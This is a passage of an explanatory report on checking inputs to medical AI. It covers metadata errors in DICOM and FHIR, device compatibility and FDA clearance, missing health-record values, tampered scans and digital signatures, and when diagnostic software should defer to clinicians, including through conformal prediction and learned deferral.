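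It can be hard to tell whether all the files in an examination have arrived. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (Iancu, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to process 157,379 examinations at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. Neither the image archive nor the receiving software could signal when a whole examination had arrived, so the team wrote a program to compare the number of files received with the number expected. About 4% of the examinations failed, most often because the two numbers differed. They usually differed because the receiving software could not accept certain types of file, including some that were not images. A mismatch therefore does not always mean that part of the scan is missing, and the system has to identify which files it lacks to find out.

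### Device identifiers and provenance records

Instead of comparing device names, a system can use the *unique device identifier* (UDI), a code that the manufacturer puts on a device's label, usually as a barcode with readable text. The code includes a device identifier, which is specific to the manufacturer and the model or version, and a production identifier, which can include the serial number, batch and date of manufacture. DICOM has a tag for the UDI (0018,1009), so an AI system could check the device identifier against its list without errors caused by differences in spelling. The serial number would also help a hospital trace a run of bad images to one faulty machine. However, the code on a scanner's label may stay the same after a software update that changes how its images look, so the system still needs the software version.

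Data not sent as DICOM files must carry this information another way. Many hospitals exchange records using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides health data into linked records of fixed types. A Device record holds a machine's manufacturer, model number, serial number, software version and UDI. A blood pressure reading can link to the Device record of the monitor that took it.

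A Provenance record describes something that happened to a piece of data. It identifies the data, the activity, the time, the person or system responsible and any earlier data used as a source. For example, a portable X-ray unit might take an image, an archive compress it and a research server remove the patient's name. If each system wrote a Provenance record, the AI software could trace the file it received back to the original image. If the archive wrote none, the chain would not show the compression, and the history might look the same as that of an image that was never compressed.

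Converting data to FHIR can also discard details. Iancu and colleagues point out that the FHIR record for imaging studies includes only a small subset of DICOM's fields. Software that receives only this record would still need the original file to check slice thickness.

### How often the tags are blank or wrong

Software can recognise a blank tag immediately. In the 151,090 Erlangen examinations from 2022 that were successfully processed, Iancu and colleagues found that the body-part tag was blank for 24% of the series (sets of related images) from imaging machines. The tag was always blank for angiography, which takes X-ray pictures of blood vessels, mainly because of system limitations.

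Laterality was missing or invalid in 95% of all series. Much of this is harmless, because a scan of the head or abdomen usually covers both sides. But the tag was also missing from many series showing body parts where the side matters: 46% for knees, 60% for shoulders, 70% for ankles, 78% for feet and 88% for hands. Some of these series may have recorded the side in Image Laterality, where the standard puts it for digital X-rays, but the analysis covered only the Laterality tag. A system that read only Laterality and rejected every blank would reject nearly half of the knee series at this hospital.

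Finding wrong tags takes more work because somebody has to look at the images. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists reviewed X-rays that the team had sorted by their DICOM tags. They changed the body part for 3.9% of 297,846 X-rays taken at one institution between 2019 and 2021, and for 12.8% of 91,490 taken at another in 2023. Some of these changes may reflect the researchers' own categories, which put X-rays of the lower spine under "abdomen". Still, the gap between the two institutions suggests that a developer cannot assume that one hospital's error rate holds at another.

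The radiologists also corrected the projection, the direction in which the beam crosses the body, for 3.3% of 87,510 chest films. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) searched for the projection in the free-text Series Description tag of chest films from several countries. Only 56.5% of 22,274 files mentioned it, and 2.9% of those that did would have led software to treat a side view as a frontal one.

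Information about where a scan came from is also often incomplete. In *DICOM Imaging Metadata*, McEnery and Tannir (2014) examined the institution name and address tags on CT scans that patients had brought to a US cancer centre from elsewhere. Ridley's *What's in a name?* reports that nearly two-thirds of almost 35,000 scans lacked full details.

Typing mistakes explain only some of the errors. *Zero-shot System for Automatic Body Region Detection* (2026) also cites inconsistent naming between institutions and differences between manufacturers' protocols. Errors caused by protocols are especially hard to eliminate. To take an image, staff choose a preset protocol that controls the machine's settings and fills in the body part. They sometimes choose a protocol meant for another body part because it gives a better picture of a particular patient, and the protocol then labels the image with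 the wrong body part.

Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, identified reused protocols as the main cause of errors at Aachen University Hospital. Only one of the four scanners they studied filled in Body Part Examined. False tag entries appeared in 15.5% of 580 images and, a year later, in 15.3% of 562. These scanners date from the 1990s, so the rates are historical, but Iancu and colleagues still describe reused protocols as a likely source of inaccurate tags. Careful staff would not solve the problem, because a protocol that enters the wrong tags may still be the right choice for the image.

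Changes to the standard create further mismatches. The standard permitted "LEG" as a body part label until 2022, and later versions replaced it with "LOWERLEG". Software that has only the current list would not recognise a correct older label.

*Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* warns that de-identification, the removal of details that could identify a patient, may also delete metadata that later processing requires. The people who do it may also alter tags deliberately. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) describes a competition that rewarded entrants for repairing faulty DICOM files as they de-identified them. The paper questions whether that was their job, and suggests that rejecting bad files may sometimes be necessary to make the source improve its metadata. In a clinic, the case for repair is stronger because rejection can delay a patient's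 result. But a repaired tag is partly a guess, and staff can review it later only if the system keeps the original value and a record of the change.

### Comparing the pixels with the tag

A second program can estimate the body part from the image and compare the result with the tag. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained one to sort X-rays into seven categories, including "incomplete chest" for films that cut off part of a lung. It classified 98.5% of the films from the second institution correctly. A companion program identifies a chest film's projection and whether the film is sideways or upside down. It has no category for mirror images, so it was not designed to catch films flipped from left to right.

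Even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones if wrong tags are rare. Suppose that a checker misclassifies 1.5% of films and that 400 of 10,000 films have wrong tags:

- Wrong tags it identifies = 400 × 98.5% = 394
- Correct tags it disputes = 9,600 × 1.5% = 144
- Share of alarms that are real = 394 / (394 + 144) = 73%

If only 10 of the 10,000 tags are wrong, the checker still flags about 150 correct ones as wrong, and just 6% of its alarms are real. The alarms are therefore least useful in hospitals with good metadata, where staff may learn to dismiss them.

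The checker and the tag can also be wrong for the same reason. Radiographers often place letters or words on a film to show the side or projection, and a neural network can learn to use these instead of the anatomy. Selby and colleagues found that a program trained on unedited films became significantly less accurate at recognising frontal views when they removed the text. A program that relies on the radiographer's marker provides little independent evidence that the marker is right. Mitsuyama and colleagues covered the outer 48 pixels along every edge of their test films to remove side markers.

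Commercial products go further and rewrite the tags. Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, studied one at a company that reads scans remotely for about 40 British hospital groups. The tool applies rules to the existing metadata and uses a neural network to analyse the pixels when the metadata are incomplete. It labelled the side correctly on all 182 knee X-rays. On chest CT, it gave the right body part for 230 of the 243 series it labelled (95%) but left another 56 unlabelled. If those count as failures, the figure falls to 77% (230 of 299). The person checking the answers could see the tool's labels, which may have encouraged agreement.

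Some metadata describe settings that a person cannot easily see in the picture. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) presents a program for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) called MR-CLIP, which turns a scan into one list of numbers and its metadata into another. Training makes the two lists similar when they belong together. The program measures this with cosine similarity, where **a** and **b** are the lists:

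similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the size of the numbers. A low similarity suggests that the metadata do not fit the scan.

To test this, the researchers planted errors in correct metadata and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen faulty record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.981 for large errors in tags that name a category, and between 0.909 and 0.976 for small shifts in numerical settings. Small changes to category tags, or the loss of a few tags, were harder to detect. The planted errors were artificial, whereas a real mistake, such as a reused protocol, may change several tags at once in a consistent way.

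None of these comparisons shows whether staff took the image the doctor wanted. *Improving Patient Safety in the X-ray Inspection Process* gives the example of a radiographer who takes a side view of the right wrist when the doctor ordered a front view. The tag may correctly describe the side view, so the system has to compare both the image and the tag with the order.

### Checking that the image shows the right patient

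Estimates of how often an image ends up in the wrong patient's record differ widely. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a hospital where the average rate for X-rays was 75 per 100,000, and another study that estimated 2 near misses per 100,000. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* describes a review of 1.7 million examinations that found 67 wrong-patient errors, about 4 per 100,000, and calls this a lower bound.

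The same paper describes a simple check that may explain part of the gap. Staff photographed patients while taking portable X-rays, and the doctors reading the X-rays also saw the photographs. The doctors noticed one wrong-patient error within the first 350 examinations and a second shortly before the 8,000th. That is about 25 errors per 100,000 examinations, several times the rate in the large review, though two errors are too few for a reliable estimate. Portable X-rays may be more prone to mix-ups than other examinations, or the photographs may have revealed errors that would otherwise have been missed.

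Software can also check a patient's identity from the scan itself. The shapes of a person's bones and organs are fairly distinctive, and a neural network can learn to convert scans into lists of numbers that are more alike for the same person than for different people. If a new chest X-ray does not resemble earlier ones under the same patient ID, the system can ask staff to confirm the identity. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* proposes this for follow-up X-rays. The method cannot check a patient's first X-ray, and surgery or a collapsed lung could make two X-rays of the same patient appear not to match.

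### How software gains a new compatible device

A camera can meet a program's technical specifications and still not be listed as compatible. EyeArt needs photographs of at least 1.69 megapixels that span 45 degrees of the retina. Many cameras could take them, but EyeArt's labelling lists only particular models, and IDx-DR's lists only one. To add a model in the US, a company can test the software with it and ask the FDA to clear the change.

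Eyenuk did this to add the Topcon NW400 to EyeArt's two Canon cameras. The FDA's clearance summary (2023) describes a study at six sites, none of which had supplied data for developing the software. Operators photographed the same people with both brands, so differences between patients could not explain a difference in results between the cameras. The accuracy analysis covered 336 eyes of 171 people. EyeArt detected more than mild retinopathy in 70 of 73 affected eyes (95.9%) with the Canon photographs and in 68 of 72 (94.4%) with the Topcon ones. About 99% of participants got a result with each brand, after pupil-dilating drops where needed.

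Few of the eyes had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the Topcon is wide, at 88.3% to 98.8%, and doesn't rule out a drop of several percentage points. The FDA received the application in November 2022 and didn't clear it until June 2023.

AEYE-DS, a rival program, made a bigger change, from the tabletop Topcon NW400 to a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. Its manufacturer ran separate studies for each camera, with first-time operators taking the photographs. Innolitics reproduces the results for the Topcon, and the summary from the FDA (2024) covers the two handheld studies:

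| Camera | People enrolled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon NW400, one photograph per eye | 531 | 93% | 91% |
| Optomed Aurora, first study | 317 | 92% | 94% |
| Optomed Aurora, second study | 362 | 93% | 89% |

Specificity differed more between the two studies of the handheld camera than between either of them and the Topcon study. Differences in patients and operators could easily hide a small effect of the camera, so the EyeArt design, which used both cameras on the same eyes, is more informative. The AEYE-DS manufacturer used this kind of design to compare two units of the handheld camera, and the software gave the same result with both in 60 of 62 paired examinations.

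These figures may understate how much changing the camera matters, because companies have little reason to seek clearance for a camera on which their software does badly. In a 2018 study, Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues tested a program that reads three-dimensional retinal scans. It gave wrong referral advice for 5.5% of patients scanned on the type of scanner used to develop it, and for nearly half of those scanned on another type. After the team retrained one part of the program on scans from the second type, the error rate on that type fell to 3.4%. Developers can therefore often adapt software to a new device, but they cannot assume it will work there without testing it.

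Makers of insulin-dosing systems face the same issue with glucose sensors, and some of their systems accept readings only from specified models.

### Missing, old and misread values in health records

Programs that read health records receive many values, each with its own source and time. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is for hospital patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The software uses up to 22 values from the patient's record, including vital signs and laboratory results, to sort patients into four levels of risk.

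"Up to 22" implies that the software can return a score when some values are missing. Developers of such tools can define a *minimum input set*, the values the software must have before it returns a score. If one is missing, the software waits for it or reports that it cannot calculate a score. Requiring more values means each score uses more information, but it also leaves more patients without a score, and in sepsis a delay can be dangerous.

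If a value outside the minimum set is missing, the software can fill the gap with an estimate, which is called *imputation*. It might carry forward the patient's last result, insert the typical value for all patients or predict the value from the patient's other results. Some programs can instead use the fact that the value is missing as information.

A hypothetical tool shows how much the choice can matter. It calculates risk from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, measured in millimoles per litre (mmol/L):

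risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.8 × lactate))

A tool calculates a risk of 31% for a patient with a lactate of 4. If the laboratory has not yet reported the lactate and the tool inserts a typical value of 1.5, it calculates 6% instead. The seriously ill patient then looks ordinary, and a clinician who sees only the percentage cannot tell that the lactate was estimated. Showing which values were measured and which were estimated would at least reveal the problem.

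Missing values are rarely random. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so a missing result may mean that the patient looks well, or that a busy team has not yet done the test. A program trained at a hospital that tests nearly everyone could handle missing results incorrectly at a hospital that tests selectively.

A tool can also misread a measurement's unit. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, and 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. The hypothetical tool estimates a risk of 8% for a patient with 2 mmol/L, but almost 100% if it reads the 18 as mmol/L. An input check can require a unit with every number, convert the number to the unit the tool uses, and reject values outside a plausible range. The range check will not catch every mistake, because a value in the wrong unit can still be plausible.

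The system also needs to know when staff took the sample, because a value may be *stale*, meaning too old to describe the patient's present state. The age limit depends on the measurement. Yesterday's heart rate is of little use in assessing a patient who is deteriorating now, whereas an adult's height hardly changes. Records often store both the time of the sample and the time the result became available, and software that uses the second may treat an old sample as new.

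### Altered and synthetic images

The checks described so far look mainly for accidental errors, but scans can also be altered on purpose. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network to insert lung cancers into CT scans and remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an inserted tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. After the researchers told them about the tampering, the figures were still 60% and 87%. A cancer-detection program misread the altered scans every time. The radiologists' percentages are rough because only three took part, but the warning evidently helped much more with inserted tumours than with removed ones, which leave nothing to look at.

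A wholly synthetic image shows no real patient, but its maker can copy the metadata from a genuine file, so the image may pass every comparison of tags. Developers can train a program to recognise the traces that image generators leave, but the program may fail on images from a newer generator.

Cryptography can show whether a file has changed without judging how the image looks. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. If the scanner stores a hash when it makes the image, the AI software can calculate the hash again when the file arrives and compare the two. But anyone who can alter the file can also calculate a new hash, so an unprotected hash sent with the file protects only against accidental changes.

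A *digital signature* uses a pair of linked keys. The scanner signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the secret key. DICOM lets systems store signatures in the file and sign only selected tags.

A valid signature proves that the signed content has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it. Images therefore have to be signed early, because if the archive signs them on arrival, an image that an intruder altered on the way from the scanner will still get a valid signature. Legitimate changes, such as compressing an image or correcting a misspelt name, also invalidate a signature that covers the changed content. The system that makes the change then has to sign the new version and record what it did.

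The signature does not prove that the original data were correct. If a radiographer selects the wrong patient on the worklist before taking an X-ray, the machine will sign the image and the wrong name together, and the signature will be valid even though the name is wrong.

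## When should a system decline to answer and leave the case to a clinician?

Even when a chest X-ray is sharp, correctly labelled and from a compatible machine, the software may estimate a 10% chance of disease, which neither confirms disease nor rules it out. Whether the system should answer or defer depends on how likely each answer is to be wrong, how much harm the mistake would do, and how much a clinician's review costs.

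### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule that a pattern-recognition program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from review. The expected loss from answering is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

In an invented example, a missed disease costs 20 units, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected costs are:

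- clear the patient: 20 × *p*
- flag the patient: 1 × (1 − *p*)
- defer to a clinician: 0.5

Clearing a patient has a lower expected loss than clinician review when the probability of disease, *p*, is below 2.5%, and flagging has a lower expected loss than review when *p* is above 50%. The system refers patients in between to a clinician. For the patient with a 10% chance of disease, the expected loss is 2 for clearing, 0.9 for flagging and 0.5 for review.

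The range of probabilities in which the system defers is not centered on 50%, because a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the symmetric case, in which both errors carry a penalty of 1. If review carries a penalty of 0.2, the system answers only when the probability is above 80% or below 20%.

If review costs *c* in the invented example, the system clears patients below *c*/20 and flags them above 1 − *c*. The band narrows as review becomes more expensive:

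| Cost of review | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% | 5% |

The range of cases the system defers narrows mostly at its upper end. When clinicians' time is scarce, the rule saves it mainly by flagging more people who are probably healthy, because clearing them would risk misses, which carry a high penalty. Once the penalty for a review exceeds about 0.952, the system never defers and flags everyone whose risk is above 4.8%. The review penalty can also differ between patients, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a hospital might set a higher penalty for reviews at night.

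The example assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician instead misses one in ten of the patients who have the disease, review costs 0.5 + 2*p*. The lower threshold is then 2.8%, and the upper threshold falls from 50% to 16.7%.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. A system is *calibrated* if about 6% of the patients to whom it gives a 6% probability of disease have the disease. If it reports 2% for patients whose true risk is 6%, it will clear them at an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too. The thresholds therefore depend on the quality of people's estimates.

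### Trading coverage for fewer errors

To judge a system that sometimes abstains, people need its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and a second measure:

error rate on answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

In another invented example, a calibrated system sees 1,000 patients. It gives 600 of them a 1% probability of disease, 250 a probability of 10%, 100 a probability of 40% and 50 a probability of 90%. With the costs above, the price of review determines how many it answers:

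| Cost of review | Coverage | Missed disease | False alarms | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 6 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 6 | 65 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 6 | 290 | 29.6% |

Deferring 350 patients to a clinician cuts the system's error rate from 29.6% to 1.7%, but the system misses the same six people with or without deferral. They are among the 600 patients with a 1% probability of disease, whom the system always clears. Because the error rate counts misses and false alarms equally, a low rate does not show that deferral has prevented any missed diagnoses.

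Researchers often use a single confidence threshold, below which the system abstains, without weighing the consequences of wrong answers and abstentions. They call this *selective classification*. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate and coverage, the share of cases the system answers. If a manufacturer reports only the error rate, readers can't tell how many cases the system leaves to clinicians. A system that answers half its cases with 99% accuracy may be less useful than one that answers nearly all of them with 97% accuracy.

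### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to a system's answers without relying on its probabilities being calibrated. Instead of one diagnosis, the system returns a list of those it cannot rule out. A simple version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside some calibration cases with known diagnoses, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, they calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the system did badly.
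3. For a 90% guarantee, they sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that would score 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

If a patient's three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3%, the system lists only one. If the probabilities are instead 55%, 35% and 10%, it lists two and can defer the case to a clinician.

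The list is guaranteed to include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new patient is a random draw from the same population, the score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other 99 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call the share of lists that include the correct diagnosis "coverage", but that word also means the share of cases answered, so the term here is *capture rate*.

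The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the new cases differ from the calibration cases only by chance. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks this assumption.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested the method on prostate biopsies with and without such a change. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the AI alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction set to 99.9%, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist. Pathologists would have to read about 13 biopsies for each error avoided.

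Olsson and colleagues then trained the system on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned with another. Errors exceeded the permitted rate at every setting. The method also failed on slides from two outside laboratories. A statistical comparison with the calibration cases did detect the change, after 49 slides for the new scanner and after 10 and 12 for the outside laboratories. A hospital could therefore use a small local sample to detect that the guarantee does not apply there.

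The method did help with unusual tissue. On 179 biopsies with rare forms of cancer or harmless tissue that looks like cancer, errors fell from 44 to 3. But the system flagged 143 of these biopsies and made the 3 errors on the other 36, a rate of 8%, compared with 1 in 619 for the ordinary biopsies it answered.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found similar failures on tissue slides from five clinics. Programs trained at three of the clinics lost their guaranteed capture rate at the other two. They also lost it when the researchers used the same kind of images but changed the proportion that showed tumours. The guarantee could therefore fail at a hospital with more disease than the calibration set, even if the equipment were identical. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but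 someone has to label those images for every new site.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Lists that included the correct diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of Black patients would still meet a 90% guarantee. In their experiment on skin lesions, the lists included the correct diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often than promised for melanomas.

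Mehrtens and colleagues also object to any use of conformal prediction for abstention, and cite the prostate study as an example of this misuse. The guarantee applies to all lists together, so it doesn't directly limit the error rate among lists with one diagnosis, which are the cases the system answers. With two possible diagnoses, a 90% guarantee can hold even if 90% of patients get both diagnoses and the other 10% get a single wrong one.

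This objection is much weaker for the prostate system than for one with a loose guarantee and few single answers. When there are two diagnoses, the error rate on single answers cannot, on average, exceed the permitted error rate divided by the share of cases with a single answer. For the prostate system, that limit is 0.1% / 78%, or about 0.13%, which is still strict. In the example with only 10% single answers, it is 10% / 10%, or 100%. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that set a confidence threshold and guarantee accuracy above it, but these methods also need representative calibration cases.

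*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the most severe failure. It tested programs that predict chronic kidney disease on patients from a different hospital population. The capture rate, which is how often a program's possible answers include the true diagnosis, fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the programs still gave a single answer for almost every patient, so about three-quarters of those confident answers were wrong. The paper suggests treating such a fall as a warning that the system is outside its valid range, but an operator can calculate the capture rate only after learning the true diagnoses, which may be too late for the first patients. Some researchers are trying to correct the method using new cases whose diagnoses are still unknown, as in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal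 Transport* (2025).

### Confident answers about unfamiliar inputs

People might expect a system to report low confidence when it receives an unfamiliar input. A hypothetical program shows why this need not happen. It judges whether a heart is enlarged from one measurement, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (ratio − 0.5)))

The program's developers trained it on ratios between 0.35 and 0.65, and a ratio of 0.6 gives a probability of 88%. If someone submits a knee X-ray and the program's measuring step finds two edges and returns a ratio of 0.9, the probability is 99.97%. The probability keeps rising with the ratio beyond the range in which anyone tested the formula, so an input far above that range gets a more confident answer than any input within it.

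Chow's rule refers a case to a clinician when the model's confidence in its top diagnosis falls below a threshold, but this can miss unfamiliar inputs. Neural networks usually divide 100% among the diagnoses on a fixed list, which may have no entry for "not a chest". Low confidence generally means that an input lies near the boundary between two diagnoses, and an unfamiliar input can lie far from both that boundary and every training image. A chest X-ray model could therefore be confident that a knee X-ray shows heart disease, and under Chow's rule the patient would be flagged for heart disease without a review.

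A separate detector can instead measure how far an input is from the training data. Developers typically run the training images through a neural network and keep the list of numbers, or *features*, that it produces partway through its calculations. They do the same for each new image and compare. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((**z** − **m**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**z** − **m**))

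Here **z** is the new image's features, **m** is the average of the training images, and **S** describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A difference in a feature counts for more if that feature hardly varied in training. The developers choose a cut-off, for example the distance that only 1% of ordinary images exceed, and the system abstains on any image beyond it.

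This would probably catch the knee, but Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that unfamiliarity scores measure how unusual a case is, not how likely the system is to fail on it. A system that relies on them will interrupt clinicians over unusual but easy cases and release confident errors on familiar but hard ones. The paper is a perspective on software that outlines organs and tumours, and it reports no experiment on this point, but the distinction also applies to diagnosis. A metal hip is rare on a scan and may not affect the reading of the lungs, whereas a faint tumour behind a rib can appear on an ordinary film.

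A detector can also miss changes that its features do not capture. If the network learned to ignore fine texture because it did not help with diagnosis in training, a detector that uses the same features may miss a new scanner that changes the texture. A detector also cannot catch a film that resembles the training images but is filed under the wrong patient's name.

### A proposal to compare every patient with the developers' data

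In May 2026 the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, published a proposal to make this kind of comparison routine. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, calls it Digital Similarity Analysis. Before using an AI device, a hospital would send the patient's image to software run by the manufacturer or an outside vendor. That software would compare it with the images used to train and test the device, and combine four measures into a composite score:

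- the image's similarity to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- its similarity to the test images as a whole
- its similarity to the closest single test image

Test images would count for more, because the manufacturer measured performance on them. If the patient's image was an outlier, the physician could forgo the device, ask for further validation of its result, or use the result with lower confidence.

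The proposal has practical advantages. Coleman notes that a training set can include plenty of people from a patient's demographic group and still contain no image like that patient's. Comparing images directly would also detect differences caused by the scanner or the operator's technique, which a written summary of patients' ages and ethnicities would miss. The manufacturer would not have to publish its data, and hospitals that cannot afford consultants might be able to afford shared software.

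But nobody has shown that the score predicts errors. Coleman acknowledges that an outlier result does not predict failure and that the thresholds need empirical testing. Finding a useful threshold would require images from real patients with confirmed diagnoses, although he lists not having to collect real-world patient data as an advantage. He suggests that Veterans Health Administration hospitals could run a pilot.

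Under this design, a patient's image could also score well because it closely resembles a test image that the device got wrong. The four measures include similarity to the test images but not the device's accuracy on the similar ones, which would be more useful to a physician. To protect trade secrets, the software would also use general visual features instead of the device's own, so it might flag differences that do not affect the device and miss ones that do.

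Participation would be voluntary, and a manufacturer with a narrow training set has the least reason to reveal how many patients fall outside it. Coleman also says the tool would not need FDA approval because it evaluates a device instead of performing the device's medical function. The agency might disagree, since the tool would analyse patients' images to influence their care. A physician who sees "lower confidence" won't know how much lower, and may make the same decision as before for a patient with an unusual image.

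### Learning where the clinician does better

Abstaining on uncertain cases helps only if the clinician does better on them than the system, and some cases are difficult for both. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the advanced stage of liver scarring, while the software was better at diagnosing early scarring. A model that chose between the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

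*Learning to defer* is the general name for methods that estimate these strengths from data. In its simplest form, with every mistake costing 1, the system defers when

probability that the clinician is right − probability that the AI is right > cost of review

Suppose a system defers when a clinician's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than 5 percentage points, a margin that accounts for the burden of review. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right and clinicians are right 98% of the time on such cases, the system defers. If the figures are 70% for the AI and 60% for clinicians, it keeps the case. To estimate these probabilities, developers need past cases with the AI's output, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. They can train the diagnostic and deferral parts together, or add a deferral part to an existing diagnostic program without retraining it.

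### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, takes the second route. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes the system. The only information CoDoC receives about each patient is the diagnostic AI's confidence score. It uses past cases to estimate how these scores are distributed among people with and without the disease, and among cases that clinicians judged correctly and incorrectly. It then defers to clinicians when a score falls in the range where it estimates they do better than the AI. Smoothing these estimates stops it from fitting chance patterns when data are scarce.

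The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram and a further opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or deferred to the recorded decision from this process:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
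| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The headline claim is a 25% reduction in false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, so the 25% figure may come from a slightly different setting.

When paired with another developer's AI on mammograms from a New York hospital, CoDoC raised specificity from the single reader's 84.5% to 90.9% and left sensitivity unchanged at 96.7%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by over three percentage points.

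The tuberculosis results are a better guide to when deferral helps. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that had read chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Bangladesh, reserving half for testing. CoDoC improved specificity over the AI alone by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the programs, with radiologists reading roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays. It made no improvement for the two most accurate programs.

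To find out whether a better rule could have succeeded, the researchers trained CoDoC directly on the test cases and allowed it to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the two strongest programs. No rule based on the confidence score alone could have done much, because there was almost no range of scores where asking the radiologists would have helped. A hospital could run this analysis on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

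All of these results are retrospective. The readers made their decisions without an AI selecting which cases they saw, and clinicians may behave differently when a system defers to them. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. Google also funded the study and employed most of the researchers. Trials in which AI and radiologists share mammogram reading use their own referral rules and provide a more realistic test.

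CoDoC's simplicity limits its use as a safeguard. It does not receive the image, so it would treat a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray identically if both had a score of 0.97. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it at an American screening centre with an AI developed mainly on British mammograms. The AI's accuracy dropped, but CoDoC recovered enough to outperform both the AI and the American readers. However, the team had first tuned CoDoC on thousands of examinations from the new centre, with known diagnoses and readers' decisions. The test therefore shows that CoDoC can adapt to a known change, but not that it would detect an unexpected one.

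### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty estimates

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares training a system to defer with measuring its uncertainty, to see which works better. The study used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the nerve fibres of the eye. Two programs learned "defer" as an extra answer alongside "glaucoma" and "no glaucoma". Five others estimated their uncertainty and deferred when it exceeded a threshold.

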